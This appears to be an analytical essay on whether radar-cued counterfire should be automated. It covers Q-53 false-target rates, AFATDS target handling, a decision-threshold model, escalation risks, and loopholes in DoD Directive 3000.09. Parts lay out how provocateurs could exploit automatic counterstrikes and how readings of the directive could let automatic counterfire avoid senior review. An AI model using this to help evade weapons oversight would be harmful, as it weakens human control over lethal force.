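The Army allowed one false target per 12 hours and planned to relax this to one per six. The Q-53 radar stayed under the original limit in its full-circle mode and its normal quarter-circle mode, but averaged 6.6 false targets per 12 hours in a mode designed for short ranges. One radar reported 23 in less than two hours, and the testers could not determine why. A year earlier the rates had been much higher, between 7 and 32 depending on the mode. Aircraft may cause some of the false targets, because a radar near a Marine Corps airfield produced about six per 12 hours in the normal mode. However, that figure comes from only 17 hours of operation, and the testers could not link the false targets to particular flights.

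DOT&E warned that an operator cannot tell such a false target from a real one and that units may end up "firing at non-enemy locations." If a battery shot automatically at every detection, 6.6 false targets per 12 hours would lead to about 13 attacks a day on places where nobody had fired. A person who saw only the same radar report would do little better, so one radar's report is a poor basis for firing whether a person or a machine decides. Checking a detection requires another source, such as a second radar, an observer or a call to the unit supposedly under fire. C-RAM, for example, can require two sensors to agree before it sounds an alarm. An automatic counterfire system could apply the same rule, so false detections alone don't prove that a human has to approve each shot.

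### From the radar to the gun

American artillery units pass targets to their guns through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). DefenseScoop's *Army working on next gen fires platform* (2023) describes the software as giving "fully automated support" for planning, coordinating and conducting fires (attacks by artillery and similar weapons). The way a unit sets up AFATDS determines how much of this work it does without a person.

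Some of the sorting happens in the radar itself. Before the shooting starts, staff officers draw zones on the map, and the radar treats a detection differently depending on where the round came from or where it is going. The US Army lists four kinds:

- A critical friendly zone surrounds troops or a site that the commander especially wants to protect. If the computer predicts that a round will land there, the radar sends a top-priority call for fire against the point of origin, unless its operator stops the message.
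- A call-for-fire zone surrounds a suspected enemy firing position. A round fired from inside it produces a call for fire with second priority, which the commander can raise to first.
- An artillery target intelligence zone is an area that the commander wants to watch. A detection there produces a report but no call for fire.
- A censor zone usually surrounds friendly guns, and the radar reports no weapons inside it.

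A call for fire is a digital request for an attack. In the Army's usual arrangement, it goes to a fires cell, the staff who coordinate artillery for a larger unit. They must "clear" the mission, which means making sure that the shells won't hit friendly troops or aircraft and that orders allow fire there. For the critical friendly zone, the radar operator can only veto the request, and other people must still approve the shot.

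AFATDS also checks each report against standards, entered by the commander's staff, for how reliable, accurate and recent it must be. It then compares the report with guidance on which targets are worth attacking and which weapons can reach them. A report that fails becomes a "suspect target," which stays on a list until better information arrives, an operator orders an attack on it anyway, or it gets too old.

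AFATDS can create targets as well as check them. If an operator has switched the function on, it combines two suspect targets of a similar type when their areas overlap by a set percentage. According to the US Army, a setting of 75% produces fewer but more accurate combinations than one of 25%. Someone who lowers the percentage therefore affects what later counts as a target, perhaps without having any particular place in mind.

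A 1990s article by ALSSA, a US military center that writes procedures for several services, describes one approval. When a missile's planned path crosses an air corridor, an amber warning appears on the AFATDS operator's screen. The operator clicks "OK," which sends a message to a liaison officer who works with the air staff. That officer approves or denies the request, and an approved mission goes digitally to the firing unit. The article says this process could be streamlined. A description of AFATDS on the Federation of American Scientists website says that in urgent cases, such as a Scud missile launcher, the system can match a weapon to a target "in seconds and without human intervention." People then have little left to do except give the order to fire.

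Units can also shorten the remaining steps. With what the US Army calls a quickfire channel, a radar sends its detections directly to a firing battery's computer, bypassing the larger headquarters. The Army recommends this for speed but requires controls to make sure that someone still clears the fire. Deciding who controls the radars involves the same tradeoff between speed and oversight. Assigning a radar directly to one firing unit allows faster fire, but a brigade that keeps control can check both the ground and the air before each mission.

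The manual suggests clearing fire into a call-for-fire zone in advance. A unit aims a loaded or ready gun at the middle of the zone, so when a round comes out of it, the gun is already aimed and the crew can fire without asking permission. The crew still fires the gun, but the staff judged who might be hurt earlier, when they cleared the zone. That judgment can go out of date. A field that was empty when an officer checked it may be full of displaced families a few hours later, and neither the radar track nor the zone's boundary will show the change.

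The Army has been looking to automate more of the steps before the order. In 2020 it tested software that used AI to find targets in satellite images and other data. Nelson, an official, told Breaking Defense (2020) that the software would replace human analysts and planners but not human decision-makers. The US Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* explains that the old AFATDS program is a single large block of code that requires an extensive process to update, and that its new version, the Artillery Execution Suite, will be quicker to upgrade. The Army says it wants to give soldiers a more usable and adaptable tool, but quicker upgrades would presumably also make it easier to change which steps require a person.

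### Turning a gun toward a shooter

At close range, the same sequence takes a few seconds. Trophy reports a shooter's location to a tank's crew, and calculating that location is easier than for artillery because the distances are short. At a range of 200 m, a 2-degree error in direction shifts the location by only 7 m. The crew can then turn the turret toward the shooter, or the turret can begin turning by itself if the vehicle links it to Trophy.

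Gunshot detectors do something similar for rifle fire, with microphones in place of radar. A bullet that travels faster than sound makes two noises: a sharp crack from the shock wave around the bullet and a bang from the muzzle. Each noise reaches the detector's microphones at slightly different times. Sound takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross half a meter, so a small cluster of microphones on a mast can work out the direction from these tiny delays. The gap between the crack and the bang gives the distance. If the bullet passes close to the detector, the distance to the shooter is about

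d = Δt × c × v / (v − c)

where Δt is the gap, *c* is the speed of sound, about 340 m/s, and *v* is the bullet's average speed. With a gap of half a second and a bullet averaging 800 m/s, the shooter is about 296 m away. The detector has to assume the bullet's speed, though, and if the bullet really averaged 700 m/s, the distance is 331 m. An error of 5 degrees in the direction would move the estimate another 26 m sideways, enough to point to the wrong house. In a city, echoes off buildings make both measurements harder.

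A remotely operated gun mount can use this direction to swing toward the sound. A gunner inside the vehicle then looks at the camera picture and decides whether to shoot. An artillery officer often has only a coordinate on a screen, but the gunner can see the place and perhaps the person there. The gunner may see a rifle in a window or a family on a balcony. Because the picture contains information that the microphones didn't have, the gunner can correct the machine's mistake, but only by taking a moment to look, which a crew that has just come under fire may not want to do.

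In a mount like this, the trigger is an electrical switch that a computer could close as easily as a finger. Modern rocket artillery is much the same. The crew of an American HIMARS launcher receives the target digitally, the launcher's computer aims the rockets, and the crew fires them from inside the cab. A hand-loaded howitzer needs soldiers, but if someone else has already cleared the mission, they mostly supply labor rather than judgment. It is technically difficult to trace a drone to its launch site or to know who is standing near a mortar, but an army could still fire automatically at the coordinate a radar gives it. Whether US policy would let such a system skip senior review is a legal question. For many of these weapons, automatic fire would require little more than changing a software setting or adding a wire to the fire button.

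## Why the human decision is placed before the counterstrike

An army could technically connect its radars to its guns and let them return fire automatically. The usual argument for keeping a person in between combines three claims. First, an incoming rocket is direct evidence of a threat, but the defender has to infer who sent it. Second, most counterstrikes can wait for a person to decide, while interception can't. Third, a mistaken counterstrike can kill people and start a war, whereas a mistaken interception usually wastes ammunition.

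Scharre (2018), a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire on their own under human supervision, and gave legal, moral and safety reasons for keeping people in decisions to kill. The three claims are narrower than those reasons. A reader could accept all three without any moral objection to machines killing people, and that objection would be reason enough to want a person to approve counterstrikes even if all three were false.

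### What the defender knows

A rocket falling on a barracks is dangerous no matter who fired it or why, so the crew can shoot it down without knowing either. This is a large part of why interception suits a machine. A counterstrike requires more information. To shell a mortar that is still firing, the defender needs its location and some idea of who is nearby. To bomb a militia's warehouses, as the US did after the attack on al-Asad, the defender also needs to know who was responsible, which radar can't determine.

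New radar echoes keep improving the predicted impact point, but they add much less information about the launch, which is already over. Even an exact point of origin would not identify who was responsible.

Evidence of the incoming weapon can also be wrong. Patriot and Aegis crews have misidentified aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) warned that software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. They also noted that some advanced systems already target the source of incoming fire automatically, which makes defense harder to distinguish from offense.

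### What waiting costs

A ship facing a very fast missile may have 15 seconds to decide, while Washington took three days to answer the attack on al-Asad. Even a few minutes can be enough to catch a false alarm. Altmann and Sauer recount that both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, from causes including sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to double-check the warnings.

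In the best-known false alarm, in 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. His decision shows that a person can catch such an error, though one case can't establish how often people would. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), warns that too much confidence in AI could lead a future officer in Petrov's position to trust the machine.

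A counterstrike can be more urgent than an interception. Defenders may have more time to intercept a long-range missile aimed at the United States than gunners have to hit a mortar team before it leaves. If time were the only consideration, an army might automate some counterfire and require approval for some interceptions.

### What a mistake costs

A needless interception can cost from a few dollars for machine-gun ammunition to $4 million for a missile. Falling wreckage can cause further damage, and if the target was an airliner, hundreds of people die. A needless counterstrike harms the people it hits and may also bring retaliation. The difference is greatest during a tense standoff, when one shell could start the fighting. On an active front, where two armies are already shelling each other, a misdirected shell can still kill bystanders but is unlikely to start a war.

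If both sides automated their counterstrikes, the two systems could also trigger each other. Suppose each side's guns return two shells for every one they detect, and a false detection triggers the first reply. If ammunition lasted, the tenth reply would be 1,024 shells. Better sensors would not stop the exchange once it began, because only the first detection was false and every later one would be of a real shell. If both sides automated only interception, the false detection would cause one burst of fire into an empty sky.

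Commercial programs have escalated by reacting to one another. Altmann and Sauer describe two booksellers' pricing programs that responded to each other in 2011 until a biology textbook on Amazon was priced at $23.7 million. They also cite the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automatic "circuit breakers" suspended high-speed trading. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether militaries could stumble into a "flash war" in the same way. No authority can impose a pause on two hostile states as a stock exchange can on its traders, so requiring a person to approve each counterstrike is a partial substitute.

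*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which automated counterattacks spread into a global war and kill almost everyone. For that to happen, governments would have to leave the systems running, or lose the ability to stop them, while the destruction mounted. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that researchers had not properly tested claims about flash wars, and reports that AI capabilities had no significant effect on how players handled a crisis in its own wargames. But those games varied what players knew about a rival's AI and did not compare automatic with human-approved return fire.

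### A threshold for automatic fire

A simple model shows how the three claims fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real and the shot would hit the right target. If so, firing at once instead of waiting for a person gains *B*. If not, firing at once costs *C*, which the person would have avoided. Automatic fire does better on average when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

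p > C / (C + B)

The defender's knowledge determines *p*, urgency determines *B*, and the harm from a mistake determines *C*. *B* is only what the defender loses by waiting. If a counterstrike is worth 1,000 now and 995 after someone has checked it, *B* is 5.

An interception with *C* = 1 and *B* = 100 has a threshold of 1/101, or about 1%, so a gun should fire even if only 2 alarms in 100 are real. A counterstrike with *C* = 1,000 and *B* = 5 has a threshold of 1,000/1,005, or about 99.5%. These numbers are invented, and only the ratio between *C* and *B* matters. The table gives thresholds for other invented values.

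| Illustrative case | C | B | Fire automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a rocket over empty ground | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Intercepting a fast object near an airline route | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Counterstrike on a town, with little lost by waiting | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Counterstrike on a town, with the launcher about to fire again | 1,000 | 200 | 83% |
| Counterstrike on empty desert, with the launcher about to leave | 10 | 50 | 17% |

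With these values, an interception near an airline route requires much more certainty than a counterstrike on empty desert. Automating only interception is therefore a rule of thumb based on typical consequences, and it can be wrong where the consequences are unusual.

The value of *p* also depends on how often the enemy fires. In one mode, the Q-53 radar averaged 6.6 false targets per 12 hours of testing. If it also detected 20 real weapons in that time, *p* would be 20/26.6, or 75%. If it detected only one real weapon in a quiet sector, *p* would be 13%. For *p* to reach 99.5%, the radar would need about 1,300 real detections for the same 6.6 false ones.

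A second sensor that confirmed every real weapon and independently rejected 99% of the false targets would raise *p* in the busier sector to 99.7%, just above the threshold for the counterstrike on a town. But this calculation covers only whether someone fired a weapon from that spot. A second radar can't show whether the crew has left or whether civilians live next door, and either would lower *p*.

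So far the model has assumed that the person catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only a share *h* of them, the threshold becomes

p > hC / (hC + B)

With *C* = 1,000 and *B* = 5, a reviewer who catches half of the mistakes still leaves the threshold at 99%. A reviewer who catches 1 in 100 lowers it to 67%. If the reviewer approves everything, the threshold falls to zero, because the review then delays the counterstrike without preventing any mistakes. The argument for human approval therefore depends on reviewers who can get information the machine doesn't have and who are free to refuse.

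### What a provocateur gains

The calculations above treat mistakes as accidents. In a provoked engagement, someone arranges the mistake and picks the time and place.

If the defender's counterstrikes are automatic, a provocateur can get a village shelled by firing one real rocket from it. More accurate sensors wouldn't prevent this, because the system has correctly traced a real weapon. With a threshold of 99.5%, one planted attack for every 200 genuine ones cancels out the average benefit of automatic fire, and a provocateur who knows the rule may well stage more.

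An attacker may be trying to damage the defender's reputation. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a June 2026 letter to the US defense secretary that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). A host country might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace. Gallego gave no example of this happening and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk.

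Automatic counterstrikes also make it easier for a third party to provoke a war between two rivals, known as a catalytic war. If both rivals strike back automatically, the third party only has to start the exchange, because each rival is then under real fire from the other. A person on either side could stop the exchange by holding fire.

When only interception is automatic, a provocateur can no longer choose who gets shelled but can still do damage. An attacker can use cheap rockets to empty the defender's launchers and save better ones for later. The defender's radar gives away its position by transmitting, which lets a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy attack it. Launchers give away their positions by firing, and repeated probes can show which speeds and headings trigger a shot. Requiring approval for each interception would not solve these problems, because a human crew also has to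 use its radar and use up interceptors.

The provocateur can also manipulate the person who approves counterstrikes. In the Modern War Institute article on catalytic war, Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival, and so may check less carefully who attacked them. Johnson's (2022) fictional scenario in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel. Disinformation and cyberattacks follow, and 85 minutes after the collision, American software recommends a nuclear strike. Neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. Leaders authorize the attacks on the advice of programs that interpret the other side's moves as preparations for war.

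A fictional scenario can't show how likely such a war is, and Johnson acknowledges that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. But the scenario does show a weakness in the principle. A person can call the other side, wait for a denial or decide that a provocation isn't worth answering. Someone who approves a recommendation within five minutes may do none of these things, and an attacker who can mislead the software can then mislead that person too.

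### Escaping launchers and expensive interceptors

Critics of human approval can point out that a mobile launcher may leave while an officer is still deciding. Suppose that the computer needs 20 seconds to produce a target, the officer needs 30 to approve it, and the shell flies for 45. The shell lands 95 seconds after the radar detects the launch, or 65 seconds without the approval. The effect depends on how quickly enemy crews move:

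- If they leave at times spread evenly between one and five minutes, 85% are still there when the shell lands with approval, and 98% without it.
- If they leave between 30 and 90 seconds, none are still there with approval, and 42% are without it.

The objection is therefore serious for the fastest crews and much weaker for the rest. Horowitz points to other delays in striking nuclear missiles carried on trucks. An attacker has to find the missiles, report their positions and get weapons there, and by then the trucks have moved.

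An army can also save time without removing the approval by speeding up the computing, following the departing truck with a drone, or using predelegation to let a junior officer decide. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argued that automation in nuclear operations could give leaders more time in a crisis if they used it properly. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) is less hopeful, because the same tools speed up the fighting and leave commanders less time to decide. An army that saves 15 seconds on computing can give the officer more time or fire sooner, and a rival that fires sooner will push it toward doing the same.

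Another objection is that interceptors can cost far more than the drones they stop, so a defender who only intercepts may run out of money or missiles long before the attacker runs out of drones. This is a good argument for counterstrikes, but they don't need to be automatic to solve the problem. If a launch team sends one drone an hour and each costs $4 million to stop, destroying the team saves $4 million an hour. Waiting 30 seconds for a person to approve the strike then costs about $33,000 on average, less than the roughly $35,000 price of one Shahed. Waiting a day would cost $96 million, so the defender has good reason to decide quickly, but little financial reason to remove the person. With cheaper interceptors, such as gun turrets, waiting costs less.

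### Deterrence through certain retaliation

Automatic retaliation might also prevent attacks. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would similarly commit a country to retaliating. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that the more automatic the box is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions."

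The Soviet Union built something that resembled this box. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the system as automatic and largely irrevocable, but if Schwartz and Horowitz's account is right, a person still made the final decision. Horowitz adds that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that a government would hand retaliation entirely to a machine.

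Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes threats more believable. In September 2023, 800 people in the UK read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, Putin threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there, but kept the final decision. In the other, a computer would launch the attack automatically. The automated threat raised people's average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points. It also led 20% to strongly oppose defying the threat, compared with 11% when Putin kept control.

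Two later studies, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 members of Parliament, used less emphatic wording. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence for an advantage from automation across all three studies as somewhat inconsistent. They also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was on, which a real adversary would find hard to confirm. In discussing arms control, Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from the outside, because the difference may be one software setting. If inspectors can't check that setting, the government the weapon is meant to deter can't either.

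One answer is to demonstrate the system. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) considers a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that fire on any foreign vessel that comes too close. It finds this "tripwire" most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the other side knows what will trigger them, and therefore recommends testing them openly. But a provocateur could learn from the same tests how to trigger the weapons. Deterrence relies on the attacker wanting to avoid retaliation, so it fails against a provocateur who wants retaliation to happen, preferably against someone else.

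Deterrence doesn't need certainty, either. In a model by Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, an alliance votes on whether to retaliate. An attacker gains *G* if nobody retaliates and loses *L* if the alliance does, and attacks only if the probability of retaliation is below

G / (G + L)

(Aambø uses the letters *B* and *C*, which stand for the defender's gains and losses in the earlier threshold.) If the attacker would lose four times as much from retaliation as it hopes to gain, a 20% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If the person deciding usually approves justified counterstrikes, the chance could easily be higher than that.

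Aambø's formulas also show that accepting a slightly lower chance of retaliating after a real attack can greatly reduce the chance of retaliating after a false alarm. Suppose four allies each vote to retaliate after 90% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms. If one vote is enough, they retaliate after nearly every real attack but also after 34% of false alarms. Requiring three votes lowers these rates to 95% and 0.4%, and requiring all four lowers them to 66% and 0.01%. These figures assume that the allies judge independently, which Aambø considers highly unlikely in practice. If all four relied on the same faulty radar picture, requiring more votes would provide much less protection.

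Governments also have reasons to keep control. Horowitz argues that leaders generally avoid limiting their own choices, though those who fear that a first strike could destroy their nuclear forces may be more tempted to automate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* finds that militaries are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions. Johnson notes that the human desire for revenge already makes retaliation believable, even when it would bring no strategic benefit.

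### Strong defenses and bolder governments

Automatic interception might make war more likely even if a person approves every counterstrike. A government that expects to stop most return fire has less to lose by attacking. If an attack would gain it 30 and the enemy's response would do 100 in damage, attacking makes no sense. With a defense that stops 90% of the response, the damage falls to 10, and the government comes out 20 ahead.

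Altmann and Sauer list missile defense among the Cold War developments that threatened stability, and the superpowers agreed to limit it. Like Sacks, they also argue that uncrewed weapons lower the political barriers to using force because they put fewer soldiers at risk. This argument plausibly extends to interceptors, but an equally effective defense would have the same effect if people approved every shot.

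Good defenses can also make retaliation less urgent by keeping people alive. If the missiles fired at al-Asad had hit a crowded barracks, the US might have struck back sooner and harder.

Human approval of counterstrikes does little to restrain a government that feels safe behind its defenses, because the government itself gives the approval. The superpowers dealt with this problem by limiting their defenses, but a country under daily drone attack is unlikely to accept such limits.

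## Which defensive weapons the rules exempt: US policy and treaty proposals

US policy would let the Army field a howitzer that fires back at a launcher without a human order, but only if three top Pentagon officials approved the weapon before formal development and again before it entered service. A gun that only shoots down incoming rockets usually would not need this senior review, and neither would a weapon fired at a launcher that an operator has selected.

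The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It is an internal policy, so Pentagon leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. On June 5, 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* required an update within 90 days, by September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public one.

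### What senior review involves

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate," and it allows autonomous weapons.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text. A sailor watching a Phalanx in automatic mode can stop it but doesn't approve each shot. The statement is true if "in the loop" includes whoever switched the gun on, but by that definition almost any weapon has a human in the loop.

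Two of the reviewers are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that:

- the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
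- its design and planned use take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- testing covers realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to fool it;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one also requires review, unless its intended use is exempt. Wiring a radar to a howitzer's firing switch would be such a conversion, even if it took little engineering. The Army could test the howitzer on a range before the second review, which is required before fielding, because the Department of Defense defines fielding as operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

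In an urgent case, any of the four officials who take part in these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the earlier version of the directive, did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 text dropped that restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to review the legality of the weapons they buy or modify.

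### The exemption for interception

Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) exempts most automatic interception from senior review. It has four conditions:

- The weapon must be operator-supervised.
- It must select and engage materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Its use must be "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks."
- It must protect an installation with personnel, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board.

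The words "to intercept" exclude counterstrikes, because a shell that lands on a mortar doesn't stop the round already in the air. The word "materiel" does little to exclude them, because a mortar, a rocket truck and a radar are all equipment, even with soldiers standing beside them.

An Army lawyer could reply that the attack is the whole barrage, so destroying the mortar after its first round intercepts the remaining rounds. The directive does not define "intercept," "local defense," "time-critical" or "saturation." Still, the argument stretches the ordinary meaning of "intercept," and if it were right, "to intercept" would add almost nothing to "defense."

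The directive's flow chart makes the mistake easier. Its test is whether the weapon is an operator-supervised, anti-materiel system that defends occupied platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks. It omits "local defense" and "to intercept," so a supervised howitzer that automatically shelled rocket launchers could pass. The paragraph should prevail because the chart is only meant to help officials decide, but someone in a hurry might read only the chart.

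An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, a legal review and the usual approvals for buying it. The Department of Defense also wants a written record of why the weapon is exempt, made before development and again before fielding.

The same gun can gain or lose the exemption depending on how people use it. Under paragraph 2.12.c, the commanders of US forces in each region must ensure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. Before reprogramming its Phalanx to fire at mortar crews on a nearby roof, a base would need senior review or a waiver.

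### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 policy exempted fewer defensive weapons from senior review than the 2023 version does. For bases, it exempted "static defense of manned installations" and didn't mention weapons located elsewhere. For ships and vehicles, it exempted only "onboard defense." Read literally, the policy let a destroyer automatically defend itself without senior review, but required review before it could automatically defend the aircraft carrier beside it. The 2023 version added "networked defense" to both exemptions, so the weapon no longer has to be on the base, ship or vehicle it protects.

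The older text also barred these weapons from "selecting humans as targets," while the newer one limits them to materiel targets. The practical difference is probably small, because both wordings seem to allow fire at an attacking aircraft with a pilot inside.

A larger change is the new exemption in paragraph 1.2.d.(3), for weapons that defend drones, robotic vehicles and uncrewed vessels on operations. The weapon must be operator-supervised and aimed at materiel, but the Department of Defense left out the requirements that it intercept something, that the defense be local and that the attack be time-critical.

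Suppose a launcher on shore fires a missile at an uncrewed American patrol boat, and the boat automatically fires back at the launcher while an operator watches. Because the launcher is equipment and the shot defends the boat, the weapon is, on a literal reading, exempt from senior review, even though it may kill the launcher's crew. The same automatic shot from a destroyer with 300 sailors on board would need that review, so the rules oddly allow more force to defend a machine than to defend people.

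This is the clearest gap in the principle, because it would let an automatic counterstrike avoid senior review without anyone stretching the meaning of "intercept." The drafters may have been thinking only of drones that shoot down incoming missiles, and Pentagon lawyers may read the paragraph that way. Rules of engagement could also forbid the counterstrike.

### When an operator has selected the launcher

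Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt whether they are used for defense or attack. Software may find and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator. Most of the counterfire sequence described earlier, from radar detection to a firing recommendation, can therefore be automatic if an operator then selects the launcher.

The operator can also select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group. The Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out a general class or model of tank. An officer who tells a battery to destroy the three rocket trucks on the screen has selected the targets. If the order is instead to destroy any rocket truck that fires from the valley in the next hour, the battery selects the targets, so it is autonomous. The radar-hunting Harpy is autonomous for the same reason.

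A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the seeker turns on. In the earlier example, a truck that had been driving for three minutes could be anywhere in an area of 7 square kilometers. A missile searching that area would probably find only that truck in empty desert, but near a highway it might find a dozen others, which would greatly weaken the claim that a person had selected the target.

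The directive also sets no minimum time for the operator's decision. An operator who looks at each launcher the software proposes for only a second, then clicks on it, has still selected it. The directive requires understandable controls and trained operators, but a counterstrike can meet the definition of semi-autonomous even if the operator's review catches almost no mistakes.

This exemption covers only weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Guns with built-in automatic counterfire would therefore still need senior review, even if the army promised to leave it off.

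### Five test cases

The land-based Phalanx used in C-RAM is clearly exempt because it shoots at rockets and mortar rounds near an occupied base while operators watch. Replacing its targeting software with an AI model would not by itself require senior review, provided that the gun was still used for the same purpose and its operators could still stop it in time. If the same gun protected an unstaffed radar station, the exemption for interception would no longer cover it, because there would be no people there to protect.

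The Department of Defense's 2012 text left unclear whether an interceptor on a hill 20 km from the base, connected to the base's radar, was exempt. In 2023 the department explicitly exempted weapons that are "not co-located with the installation," so this interceptor is exempt too. The distance limit is unclear because "local" is not defined by distance.

On the best reading of the directive, a howitzer that automatically shells the point of origin of incoming fire is not exempt, because it doesn't intercept anything. The directive also excludes "unguided munitions," which include ordinary artillery shells, but this exclusion makes more sense as applying only to the shell, not to the software that selects the target. Phalanx also fires unguided rounds, and it wouldn't need the exemption for interception if firing them put the whole gun outside the policy.

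The senior reviewers would then have to consider the radar's false targets and the chance that an enemy would fire from a village on purpose. They could refuse, or approve the howitzer only for open desert with a second sensor confirming each launch. If they approved it, nobody would have to authorize individual shots. An army that wanted to avoid the review could have an officer select each launcher instead.

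The US exemption that covers jammers doesn't distinguish between an incoming munition and its source. Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and the Department of Defense gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example in 2012. The paragraph doesn't require an operator who can intervene, and the jammer doesn't have to be defending anything. It could automatically jam an incoming drone's control link, the ground station that the drone's pilot is using, or a radar across the border. The exemption is presumably so broad because jamming itself doesn't kill anyone, but a government that suddenly lost an early-warning radar might take it as the start of an attack.

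The hardest case is a satellite that fires at ballistic missiles shortly after launch. A missile is materiel, the satellite would be intercepting it, and the interception is time-critical because the missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. However, a shot over another continent is hard to call "local defense," and a whole country is not obviously an "installation." The Pentagon could point out that networked defense has no distance limit, but the safer reading is that the satellite would need senior review. If an operator selected each missile, or a particular salvo, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

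### The 2026 order and the counter-drone memo

Trump's instruction to update the directive is one sentence long and doesn't mention interception, launchers or the exemptions. The White House wants an annual review to keep up with AI, and "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for how the forces use AI.

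If a new version of the directive deleted "to intercept" from paragraph 1.2.d.(2), it would exempt some automatic counterstrikes near a base. Adding those words to 1.2.d.(3) would close the gap for uncrewed boats. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure. For the principle, the most useful update would be a definition of "intercept."

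Senator Gallego told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would change its policy without thinking through the consequences, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make war easier. Horowitz was less worried about an update, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions to use force into law. Both could be right, because commanders have every reason to reject a gun that hits friendly troops, but a gun that reliably hits a village chosen by a provocateur would still pass a reliability test.

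Pentagon leaders have sped up the ordinary reviews that exempt weapons still face. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, described a September 28 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told approval authorities to treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an authority hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester is to notify Hegseth's office.

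Hegseth issued a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated November 5. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The correction mostly changed which lawyers handle the paperwork. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and the guidance no longer includes a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel.

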